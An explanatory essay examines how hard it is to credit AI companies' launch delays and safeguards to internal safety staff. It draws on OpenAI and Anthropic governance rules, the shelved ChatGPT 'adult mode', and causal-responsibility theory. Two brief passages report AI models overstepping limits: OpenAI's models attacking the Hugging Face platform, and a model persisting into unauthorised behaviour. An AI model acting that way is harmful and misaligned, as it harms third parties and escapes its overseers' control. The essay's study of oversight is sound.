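# The difficulty of attributing AI launch changes to internal safety staff

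## How a model launch is decided and what counts as changing it

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of those models. These staff test a model before its release and advise on whether, when and how to release it. Sometimes the company then cancels the release, postpones it, limits who can use the model or adds protections. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether safety staff caused such a change, because it could also have come from a government request, a product that wasn't ready, or an executive who had already decided to wait.

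Almost all of the process happens in private, but outsiders can read the published rules on who advises and who decides.

### From trained model to release

OpenAI sets out its procedure in a safety framework, a company's published rules on what tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to such harm. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development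 for a Critical one.

Suppose OpenAI has finished training a model. Staff run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined misuser could extract. The company has decided in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any context needed to interpret them. The launch decision comes later, but the choice of tests and the effort put into them can affect everything that follows.

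Outsiders can't clearly tell which team does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 and gave its duties to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

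The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. A model over a threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could come about, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

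All of this is advice. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since the framework explicitly gives the group no power to "filibuster".

Staff have more power to pause work earlier, during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which a serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This authority covers training runs and evaluations but does not extend to the release.

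The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee, oversees the chief executive. CIO Dive reported that when the board formed the committee in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, and under the 2025 framework the board can reverse an executive's decision. Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever halted a release. The heads of the safety teams now inform the committee instead of sitting on it. Company leadership briefs the committee on test results for major releases,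 and the committee has "regular engagement" with safety and security staff. A tester's worry may therefore reach the committee directly, or only as described by the executives whose decision is under review.

OpenAI has had at least one other body for reviewing models before release, the deployment safety board, a joint panel with Microsoft, its long-standing partner and investor. The Preparedness Framework doesn't mention the board, so an outsider who follows the published steps may miss a place where someone changed a launch.

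OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds measures that reduce the risk. OpenAI also justifies in writing the risk it does accept, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment.

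At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the staff's report takes the form of a Risk Report. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around these reports and sets rules for their publication, redaction and external review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models, whereas OpenAI's two reports belong to a particular deployment. It also has a section on the review that takes place before Anthropic's employees start using a model. The decision to allow that use can come before any public launch.

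Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings. These powers concern scrutiny of the reports, and none of them would let the Trust hold back a model.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whom staff could notify anonymously if they thought the company was breaking its own rules. Anonymity protects the employee, but if a notice led to a delay, even the officer might not know whom to credit.

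Some of the people testing models inside these companies are not employees. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

### What a launch change can look like

A launch change is a release that the company cancels, delays or restricts, or one that ships with safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. Running roughly from the most visible to the least, the main forms are:

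- Cancellation: the model never comes out.
- Delay: the model comes out later than planned, which outsiders notice only if they knew the plan.
- Restricted or staged access: the company starts with a few trusted customers, checks identities, caps usage, or withholds the option of training the model further.
- Reduced abilities: staff remove dangerous material from the training data, or cut the model off from the internet or from certain tools.
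- Monitoring: software watches for dangerous requests, human reviewers look at what it flags, and the company bans some users.
- A refusal or a filter: staff train the model to turn down one more type of request, or block one more type of answer.

Even the changes at the top of the list can be hard to classify. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, the Associated Press reported a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026), while Ray (2026) reported a shelving in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. A change that looks like the work of cautious staff can also originate outside the company. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks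 OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Without that report, an outsider could easily have attributed a staged launch to the company's own safety reviewers.

Changes further down the list rarely have a public date or author. When companies release a major model, they publish a system card reporting its tests and safeguards. A reader can learn from the card that the model has a filter for certain biology questions, but not whether the filter was planned from the start or added in the final week before launch because one tester insisted. OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it reserves the right to summarise or redact it.

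Two features of OpenAI's process make small changes even harder to trace. The company expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it built for earlier ones. A filter that somebody fought for on one launch may therefore ship with the next five without any argument, and whether that person changed one launch or six depends on how one counts. The advisory group also commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If the group does its job well, most of its influence will take the form of extra filters or tighter access rules, which are the hardest changes for outsiders to see.

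Some changes to a launch happen before it is announced. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It cited an incident in which its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A pause like that probably delays releases that had no public date.

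### Objections, results, rules and decisions

If a company delays a model for three weeks and tells reporters it had "safety concerns", the phrase could refer to an employee who objected, a team whose tests came out badly, a written rule that required safeguards the company hadn't finished, or an executive who chose to wait. A single launch may involve all four, and people who credit "the safety team" with the delay usually don't say which they mean.

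At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about a possible breach of the framework and can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. An objection is one person's judgement, which may be right even without a test score to support it, and the executives may still overrule it.

Test results can delay a launch even when nobody objects to it. A score above the threshold sends the model to the advisory group, even if nobody who ran the test was worried. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold only because its tests could not rule that out, so a model may ship with extra safeguards although nobody showed that it was dangerous.

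People who helped write a company's safety framework may still influence its launches after they have left. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards for its release. The framework had included that threshold since its first version, in December 2023. The safeguards are hard to credit to one group because they seem to have depended on both the staff who measured Astra and whoever drafted the threshold almost three years before. Outside events can also affect the safeguards. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival.

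The executive's decision is the easiest of these to identify and the least informative. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides on every release, so "the chief executive delayed it" will be true of nearly any delay, whatever its cause.

### Why people argue about it

The question matters most to people deciding whether to take a safety job at one of these companies, and to critics who think they shouldn't. Remmelt Ellen (2024) made the critics' case in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level or better AI these companies hope to build.) Ellen argued that safety methods cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that safety research often ends up making products more useful or giving other researchers ideas for new capabilities. Ellen also argued that competition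 pushes companies towards commercial work, and that an employee told to do that work can "abide, or get fired". Employing safety researchers also helps a company recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which Ellen called safety-washing.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at these companies, disagreed and replied that working at one of them, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. A commenter in the same discussion argued that the companies may well build superintelligence whether or not safety-minded people join, and that a job they turn down goes to someone who is on average less skilled and less motivated towards safety. The commenter also argued that beliefs inside an organisation tend to converge, so a few people who argue persuasively for caution can shift what everyone there takes for granted. The commenter added that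 colleagues find it easier to dismiss a worried safety specialist than a worried engineer. If that is right, some of the most effective objections inside these companies come from people who aren't safety staff.

Good evidence about launches would settle only part of the disagreement between Ellen and the commenter. A well-documented case of staff stopping a dangerous release would count heavily against the idea that employees can only obey or leave. It would do little to answer Ellen's complaint that safety research helps advance capability research, since that harm would occur however carefully the company handled its launches. A documented case of executives overruling their staff would support Ellen, but the commenter could answer that a less concerned employee would never have objected. A publicly announced delay, the kind of case people cite most readily, may be the least useful evidence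 because the commenter can read it as staff influence and Ellen can read it as advertising.

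## What it would take to show that staff caused a change

Saying that safety staff changed a launch implies that it would have gone differently if they had done nothing. Under the but-for test, which lawyers and philosophers both use, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. If a tester objects to a model and the company then delays it by three weeks, the objection caused the delay only if the company would otherwise have kept to its date. No company has a record of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the objection.

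The test is harder to apply when a change has several plausible causes, as launch changes often do. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to shelve an erotic version of ChatGPT had at least five.

### The "adult mode" case

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company delayed it again, saying it wanted to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode' even further*. Later that month OpenAI told the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. It still had no launch date in September, as the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

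Adult mode is a feature and not a model, but the company announced a release and then held it back, so the problem of attribution is the same. Journalists also covered the case unusually well. The Financial Times story, which other outlets summarised, and earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal offer these candidate causes:

- Staff: some employees asked whether the product fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). A former senior employee said that the issue had contributed to their leaving, as Business Today (2026) relayed.
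- Advisers: in January OpenAI briefed its handpicked advisory board on wellbeing and AI, whose members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder.
- Investors: some saw a small upside and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. They had taken fright when Grok, a chatbot from the rival company xAI, generated child sexual abuse material, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).
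- Age checks: OpenAI's software for estimating a user's age was wrong more than 10% of the time, and it took about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI replied that the error rate was in line with the industry's.
- Strategy: OpenAI was dropping "side quests" to concentrate on coding assistants and other work tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. It announced the closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week.

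OpenAI's stated reason was that it lacked "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment, and wanted to do long-term research first. That is a safety reason, but the company could have given it no matter which of the five had influenced its leaders. It is also unclear how many of the employees who objected were safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) named staff first in its headline but suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

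If every employee had kept quiet, investors would still have worried about their money and the age checks would still have failed. If any of the other four causes was enough to stop adult mode, the staff's objections fail the but-for test. But the investors' worries fail it too, because without them the staff's objections would have been enough. Every cause on the list fails in the same way, so by this test nothing seems to have caused OpenAI to shelve adult mode.

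An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to produce it alone. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with an election that Mr. B wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would make no difference, so under the but-for test none of his voters caused the victory. If he had won 6–5, each of his six supporters would have caused it.

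The but-for test can also fail because of timing. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken anyway. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, even though her rock broke the bottle. An AI company could easily face a similar situation. Suppose a tester persuades the chief executive on Monday to hold a model back, and a government request arrives on Wednesday that would have led the company to hold it back anyway. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the tester caused the delay.

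Chockler and Halpern use a looser definition, which Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, A is a cause of B if B would have depended on A after some change to the other facts. One vote in the 11–0 election counts as a cause because it would have been decisive if five of the other voters had switched sides. Suzy's throw counts because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. A further condition rules out Billy's throw, since his rock never hit the bottle. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares this definition with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome.

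If each of the five candidates was sufficient to stop adult mode, all five pass Wright's test, and a staff member could fairly claim to be among the causes. In that case, though, adult mode would have been stopped even without that staff member. Somebody deciding whether to take a safety job probably cares more about whether they would change the outcome than about whether they would count as one of its causes.

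The history of the case gives some reason to doubt that each cause was sufficient. The advisers objected in January, but in mid-March OpenAI was still saying that adult mode would come. At least one senior employee had also objected early. Futurism, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January after she had told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to an allegation of sex discrimination, which Beiermeister denies, and said that it was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither her opposition nor the advisers' stopped the project that winter.

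The objections of staff and investors could still both have been necessary. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders would have launched adult mode if only one group had objected. In that case both groups pass the but-for test, and each can truthfully say that adult mode would have launched without its objections. Adding up such claims across a company would therefore credit people with more changes than the company made.

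### Degrees of responsibility

A vote for the winner is a cause of the outcome in both the 11–0 and 6–5 elections, but it seems to matter less in the 11–0 election. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that was not a cause and 1/(k+1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the winner's supporters has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

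If we assume that each of the five causes of the adult-mode decision was sufficient, the decision depends on the staff only after we remove the advisers, the investors, the age-check errors and the change of strategy. Then k is 4 and the staff's responsibility is 1/5.

A degree of responsibility of 1/5 does not mean that staff deserve 20% of the credit, because degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. The five fifths do here, but the eleven voters' sixths add up to nearly 2, and the six voters in the close election have a total of 6. The 1/5 is also not the probability that staff made the difference, which is zero on the assumption behind the calculation.

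The figure also depends on how one counts the causes, so an advocate for the staff and an advocate for the investors could both calculate it correctly and get different answers. The Next Web reported that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. If this was also a sufficient cause, the staff's responsibility falls to 1/6. If the investors' worries and the new strategy were really one commercial motive, it goes back up to 1/5.

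How the company made the decision matters even more. Suppose OpenAI's leaders would have shelved adult mode only if at least three of the original five problems were present. The staff's objection becomes decisive once one removes two of the other problems, so its responsibility is 1/3. If the leaders would have acted only when all five were present, its responsibility is 1. The same published list of causes is therefore compatible with a responsibility of 1/5, 1/3 or 1, and outsiders don't know which rule, if any, the leaders followed.

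One can average over that uncertainty. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks. The marksman with the bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. If nobody knows who had the bullets and all ten are equally likely, each has an expected responsibility of 1/10. They call this expected value the degree of blame when it is based on what the agent believed before acting. An outsider who thought the three decision rules for adult mode equally likely could give the staff an expected responsibility of about 0.51, though that figure depends mostly on the guess that the rules are equally likely.

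Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. That makes it useful for deciding whom to thank, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if the staff left.

### What a record of many launches could show

If a single launch is too complicated to analyze, a record of many launches might still be informative. Computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much such a record can establish. Their central quantity is the probability of necessity, which expresses the but-for test as a probability. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred.

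In an invented record of 40 launches, staff objected to 20, and the company changed 12 of those. Nobody objected to the other 20, and the company changed 6 of them. The company therefore changed 60% of the launches with an objection and 30% of those without.

Assume first that objections fell at random, as if somebody had tossed a coin before each launch to decide whether staff would object. Tian and Pearl call this condition exogeneity. Writing p for the rate of change with an objection and q for the rate without one, they show that the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

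- Lower limit: (p − q) / p, or zero if q is larger than p. Here that is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%.
- Upper limit: whichever is smaller of p and 1 − q, divided by p. Here that is 0.6 / 0.6, or 100%.

Between 6 and 12 of the 12 changes would not have happened without the objection. The range is wide because the record shows how many launches would have changed anyway but not which ones. Without any objections, the company would have changed about 6 of the first 20 launches. If all 6 are among the 12 it did change, the objections caused the other 6 changes. If all 6 are instead among the 8 launches that went ahead unchanged despite an objection, the objections caused all 12 changes and also prevented 6 others.

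An objection could prevent a change if an executive who feels pushed refuses a delay they would have chosen unprompted. If we assume this never happens, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the range shrinks to a single figure, 50%. They also point out that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness when it more than doubles the rate, because the probability of necessity must then be above one half. The rate in the invented record exactly doubles, so it would just miss that standard. These limits also assume that the rates are exact, but a sample of 40 gives only rough estimates.

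The same record can also help estimate how many of the launches that nobody objected to, and that the company left unchanged, would have changed if somebody had objected. This may be closer to what a prospective employee wants to know. Tian and Pearl call the share that would have changed the probability of sufficiency. The invented record had 14 such unchanged launches, and assuming that staff objected at random, between 6 and 12 of them would have changed. A company could have many such missed opportunities even if most of the objections its staff did make were redundant.

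All of this depends on objections falling at random, and they don't. Competent staff object to the models that worry them, which are often the models that executives, investors and governments worry about too. The following invented breakdown has exactly the same totals as before:

| | Staff objected | Nobody objected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 12 launches, 12 changes | 6 launches, 6 changes |
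| Milder models | 8 launches, 0 changes | 14 launches, 0 changes |
| All models | 20 launches, 12 changes | 20 launches, 6 changes |

Executives at this company change the launch of every dangerous model and no others, whether or not staff object. Launches that staff object to are twice as likely to change, but only because staff object more often to dangerous models. Every change would have happened without the objections, so the true probability of necessity is zero.

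The totals are equally compatible with a company where none of the 12 changes would have happened without an objection. Tian and Pearl prove more generally that if objections aren't made at random, a record like this cannot rule out any share from 0 to 100% for the changes that needed one. Adding more launches of the same kind would not narrow that range.

The bias can also run the other way. Tian and Pearl give a made-up lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, against 14 of those who did not, so the drug seems to add very little risk. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took it died, against 28 of those who did not, so the drug seems to protect patients. Yet the two sets of figures together imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. The terminally ill patients, who would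 have died with or without the drug, had avoided it.

Safety staff may behave like those patients if they save their objections for launches that nobody else is going to stop. A tester who hears that a model is already certain to slip has little reason to use up influence by objecting. A simple comparison would then make objections look less effective than they are. In the lawsuit, the randomised trial reveals this pattern. The equivalent experiment for launches would require a company to silence its testers at random, which a company with dangerous models has good reasons not to do.

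More detailed records are a more realistic remedy. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits by using other measurements taken in the same studies. In the invented table, the useful measurement is how dangerous each model was. The company changed every dangerous model, with or without an objection, so for those models both limits are exactly zero. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also narrows the limits, using partial knowledge of which factors influence which. Both remedies need information that AI companies mostly keep to themselves, such as full test results and a list of who objected. The launches that outsiders hear about are also not a fair sample of all launches. Even a good comparison of many launches would not settle what happened in one of them.

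Tian and Pearl also acknowledge that their probabilities are too crude for causes that work through several stages, where one also has to know the steps between cause and effect. An objection usually passes from a tester to a manager to a review panel, which advises an executive, so for a single launch it makes sense to look at those steps.

### Evidence from inside a single launch

Historians and political scientists who study single decisions often use process tracing. They ask what evidence a supposed cause would have left, then look for it in letters, minutes and testimony. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false.

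In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a staff objection caused a company to delay a launch. The company then announces that it delayed the launch "for safety". Assume the chance of such an announcement is 90% if an objection caused the delay. It might still be 60% if something else did, since safety is a respectable reason to give for a product that wasn't ready. Out of 200 such delays, staff objections would have caused 100, and 90 of those would come with the announcement. Of the other 100, 60 would also come with it. Staff objections would therefore have caused 90 of the 150 delays with an announcement, so the reader's estimate should rise from 50% to 60%.

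In a second invented case, the reader finds a memo, dated before the change, in which a tester asks for the delay that the company later made. People often don't write such requests down, so in this example the chance of finding a memo is only 50% if the claim is true, and 5% if it is false. The same arithmetic gives 50 true cases out of 55, or 91%. The memo is much stronger evidence than the announcement, although a reader is less likely to find a memo than an announcement when the claim is true.

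Missing evidence should also change the reader's estimate. If the company in the first case delays the model and says nothing about safety, the estimate should fall from 50% to 20%, because a company with a safety reason would usually have given it. If the reader in the second case searches for a memo and finds none, the estimate should fall only to 34%. OpenAI's explanation in early March that adult mode had to wait for higher-priority work is weak evidence against crediting staff with that delay. Its strength depends on how readily OpenAI would have admitted to a safety problem in a product it still intended to sell.

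The weak point of these calculations is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. A tester who writes a worried memo before every launch will eventually write one before a delay that happens for other reasons. If the 5% becomes 40% to allow for such a tester, the memo raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 56%. To judge one memo, an outsider would have to know roughly how many similar memos the company ignored.

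The memo's value as evidence also depends on what would be true if the claim were false. The 5% makes sense if the alternative is that executives had already chosen to delay and never listened to the tester. But suppose the alternative is that the tester did persuade them, and investors would have forced the same delay a week later. The memo would exist in either case, so finding it gives the reader no reason to favor the claim over this alternative. Process tracing is good at showing which cause produced the delay. To learn whether something else would have produced it anyway, one needs evidence about the other causes, such as a letter from the investors or an executive's note about what to do if the tests came out clean.

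Several pieces of evidence can make a stronger case together if they are independent. If an announcement and a memo were independent of each other, the reader would reach 94%. News coverage is often less independent than it looks. Inquirer, The Next Web, Business Today and Engadget all reported that staff had objected to adult mode, but all four were summarising the same Financial Times story, so together they provide little more evidence than one article would. None of them describes the discussion in which OpenAI's leaders made the decision, which would provide the most useful evidence. The coverage makes it very likely that staff objected, but it doesn't show how much their objections mattered.

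### Without whom, exactly?

The but-for test depends on what would have happened without the staff. "Without the staff" can describe more than one situation, and better evidence would not settle which one to use.

Consider a tester who designs a new test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The model scores above the company's threshold, the tester argues for a month's delay, and the company agrees. The numbers here are again invented:

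- The tester does the same work but keeps quiet at the end. The high score still exists and still goes to a review panel. Say there is an 80% chance that the delay happens anyway. The objection then added 20 percentage points.
- The company had hired somebody else for the job. The replacement might not have thought of the test, or might have argued less well. Say the chance of a delay is 60%, so that having this particular tester added 40 points.
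- The company has no safety team. Nobody writes the test or the threshold, and no panel meets. Say the chance of a delay is 10%, because a customer or a government might still intervene. The team added 90 points.

All three figures describe the same delay, and which one to use depends on the decision being made. An employee wondering whether to speak up at a meeting needs the first. Someone choosing between a safety job and another career needs the second, and should also consider what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. A board setting the safety budget needs the third, as does a legislator who might require companies to have a safety team. In the dispute over working at AI companies, people easily switch between these figures without noticing. A job applicant may learn very little from the claim that "the safety team stopped the launch", even if it is true against the third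 baseline.

The order of the three figures can also change. If the replacement would have been just as good, the second figure falls to zero while the third stays at 90. If five testers all saw the same alarming score and any one of them could have won the argument alone, the team made the difference but no single tester did, as in the 11–0 election.

How much staff influenced adult mode also depends on the baseline. If the employees who disliked the idea had kept quiet, OpenAI would still have had its figures on the age checks. But those figures came from internal testing, according to The Next Web. Without anyone to do that testing, OpenAI's leaders might not have known how many children the system would let through, and might have found the product easier to defend. Staff would then be partly responsible for the "age checks" entry on the list of causes, and their influence would be larger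 than the complaints alone suggest.

Nobody can observe any of these alternatives, because each launch happens only once. The case where the tester stays silent is the easiest to imagine, since only one conversation has to change, but even the executive who took part may not know what would have happened otherwise. The case where someone else holds the job requires knowing whom the company would have hired. The tester's actual successor is a poor guide to what that person would have done, because the successor works on a later model and inherits the tester's tests.

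A version of the company without a safety team is the hardest comparison to specify. It would probably differ in many other ways, including which researchers joined, what investors expected and whether it had published a safety framework. It might also have released something harmful years earlier and built a safety team in response. Real reorganisations do not create anything close to this hypothetical company. For example, after the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, other senior staff continued testing models under rules that the earlier staff had helped to write.

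## Delays that stay invisible and cases that become public

People can weigh the causes of a launch change only if they know the launch changed. Sam Altman had announced adult mode in advance, so reporters could ask about every postponement. AI companies seldom announce a launch date so far ahead. If a company privately plans to release a model in May and its safety staff get the date moved to July, customers see the July release without knowing it was delayed.

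### Changes that leave no trace

The public could easily have missed OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI attributed the delay to security concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first. If the newspaper had not found out, OpenAI might have said nothing, and outsiders would have seen only a gap between one Astra model and the next.

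Other problems never reach a formal review. Suppose a tester notices in March that an unfinished model is too good at planning cyberattacks. The tester tells the engineer in charge of the training data, who removes some of the relevant material that week. When the review panel gets its report in June, the model scores below the threshold, so the panel has no objection and the launch goes ahead on time. The tester may have made more difference than a colleague who wins a bitter argument in the week before a launch. But there was no dispute or delay, and the only written record may be a short message between the tester and the engineer.

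Something similar may have happened on a larger scale with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designated the model Critical on September 1, 2026, which required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that "we significantly strengthened our protections" against harmful cyber actions by the model. Most of that work must have come before the designation. The "we" could refer to testers who demanded the protections, security engineers who had always intended to build them, or managers who expected the requirement and wanted to avoid a late launch. Outsiders also can't tell whether the September 3 release was late without knowing OpenAI's original target date.

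The hardest changes to detect are plans that product teams drop because they expect a refusal. A manager might want a chatbot to make bank transfers without asking the customer to confirm each one, but decide not to propose it because safety reviewers turned down something similar last year. The reviewers have then changed the product without reviewing the plan. They may never learn that the plan existed, in which case even a completely honest reviewer could not report it.

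### Power that shows in no decision

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure who had power over governments. In the 1930s, Carl Friedrich wrote that someone had privately asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course, which implied that its influence was small. Friedrich disagreed, because officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to possible moves. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they usually guessed right. Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

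Counting the launches that a safety team has blocked repeats Crowe's mistake. A team that everyone takes seriously might block very few, because colleagues bring it only the proposals they expect to pass.

In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who studied only the decisions a community made were missing a second "face" of power, which keeps some matters from ever coming up for decision. Their paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defines nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This differs from deciding not to act, because the issue never reaches the point of decision. One of their examples comes from a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they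 knew that the town held rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and had few professionals among its leaders.

Friedrich's rule suggests safety staff could have more influence than outsiders can see, while the Springdale example suggests they could have less. A tester who believes the company will ship the model regardless may never put their concerns in writing. The company's files will then contain no overruled objection, and an investigator who reads them may conclude staff and executives agreed. OpenAI's rules allow any employee to raise a concern, but that is little help to someone who thinks raising one would be pointless or bad for their career.

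Anticipated reactions can also make weak people look powerful. Bachrach and Baratz imagine a president who sends Congress only bills that most of its members will like. Congress passes all of them, but that doesn't mean the president has power over Congress. A safety panel that asks only for what the chief executive is willing to give would also get everything it asked for. If OpenAI's executives turned out to have accepted every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, we couldn't tell from that alone whether they were deferring to the group or the group was recommending only what it expected them to accept.

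People can also guess wrong. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz suggest a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone grudgingly does what they think another person wants and later finds that they misread that person. The manager with the bank-transfer plan may have given up something the reviewers would have approved with a small change. Whether the reviewers caused that loss depends on the baseline. The manager would have gone ahead if there had been no safety team, so the team's existence made the difference, though no particular reviewer did because none of them objected to anything.

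### Whether hidden influence can be tested

Anyone who wants to believe that safety staff are influential can read any launch record as confirmation. They can count a blocked launch as evidence of influence and explain the absence of blocked launches by assuming that executives anticipated the staff's objections. The record can't support this theory, because the theory would fit any record.

Wolfinger (1971) made much the same complaint about the concept of nondecisions in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. He objected that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and needs data that would be difficult or impossible to collect, and that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions. According to Wolfinger, nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, including the people who invented the term.

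Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but argued that one can observe the grievance and the pressures that keep it from becoming an issue. To the charge that their approach required mind-reading, they replied that courts routinely infer intentions from behaviour. They later accepted that critics were basically right to ask how anyone could establish a non-event, and that the question needed a better answer. In an AI company, someone with access to the files could look for possible evidence, such as a tester's private notes, an abandoned product plan, or a message in which one manager warns another that "safety will never approve this".

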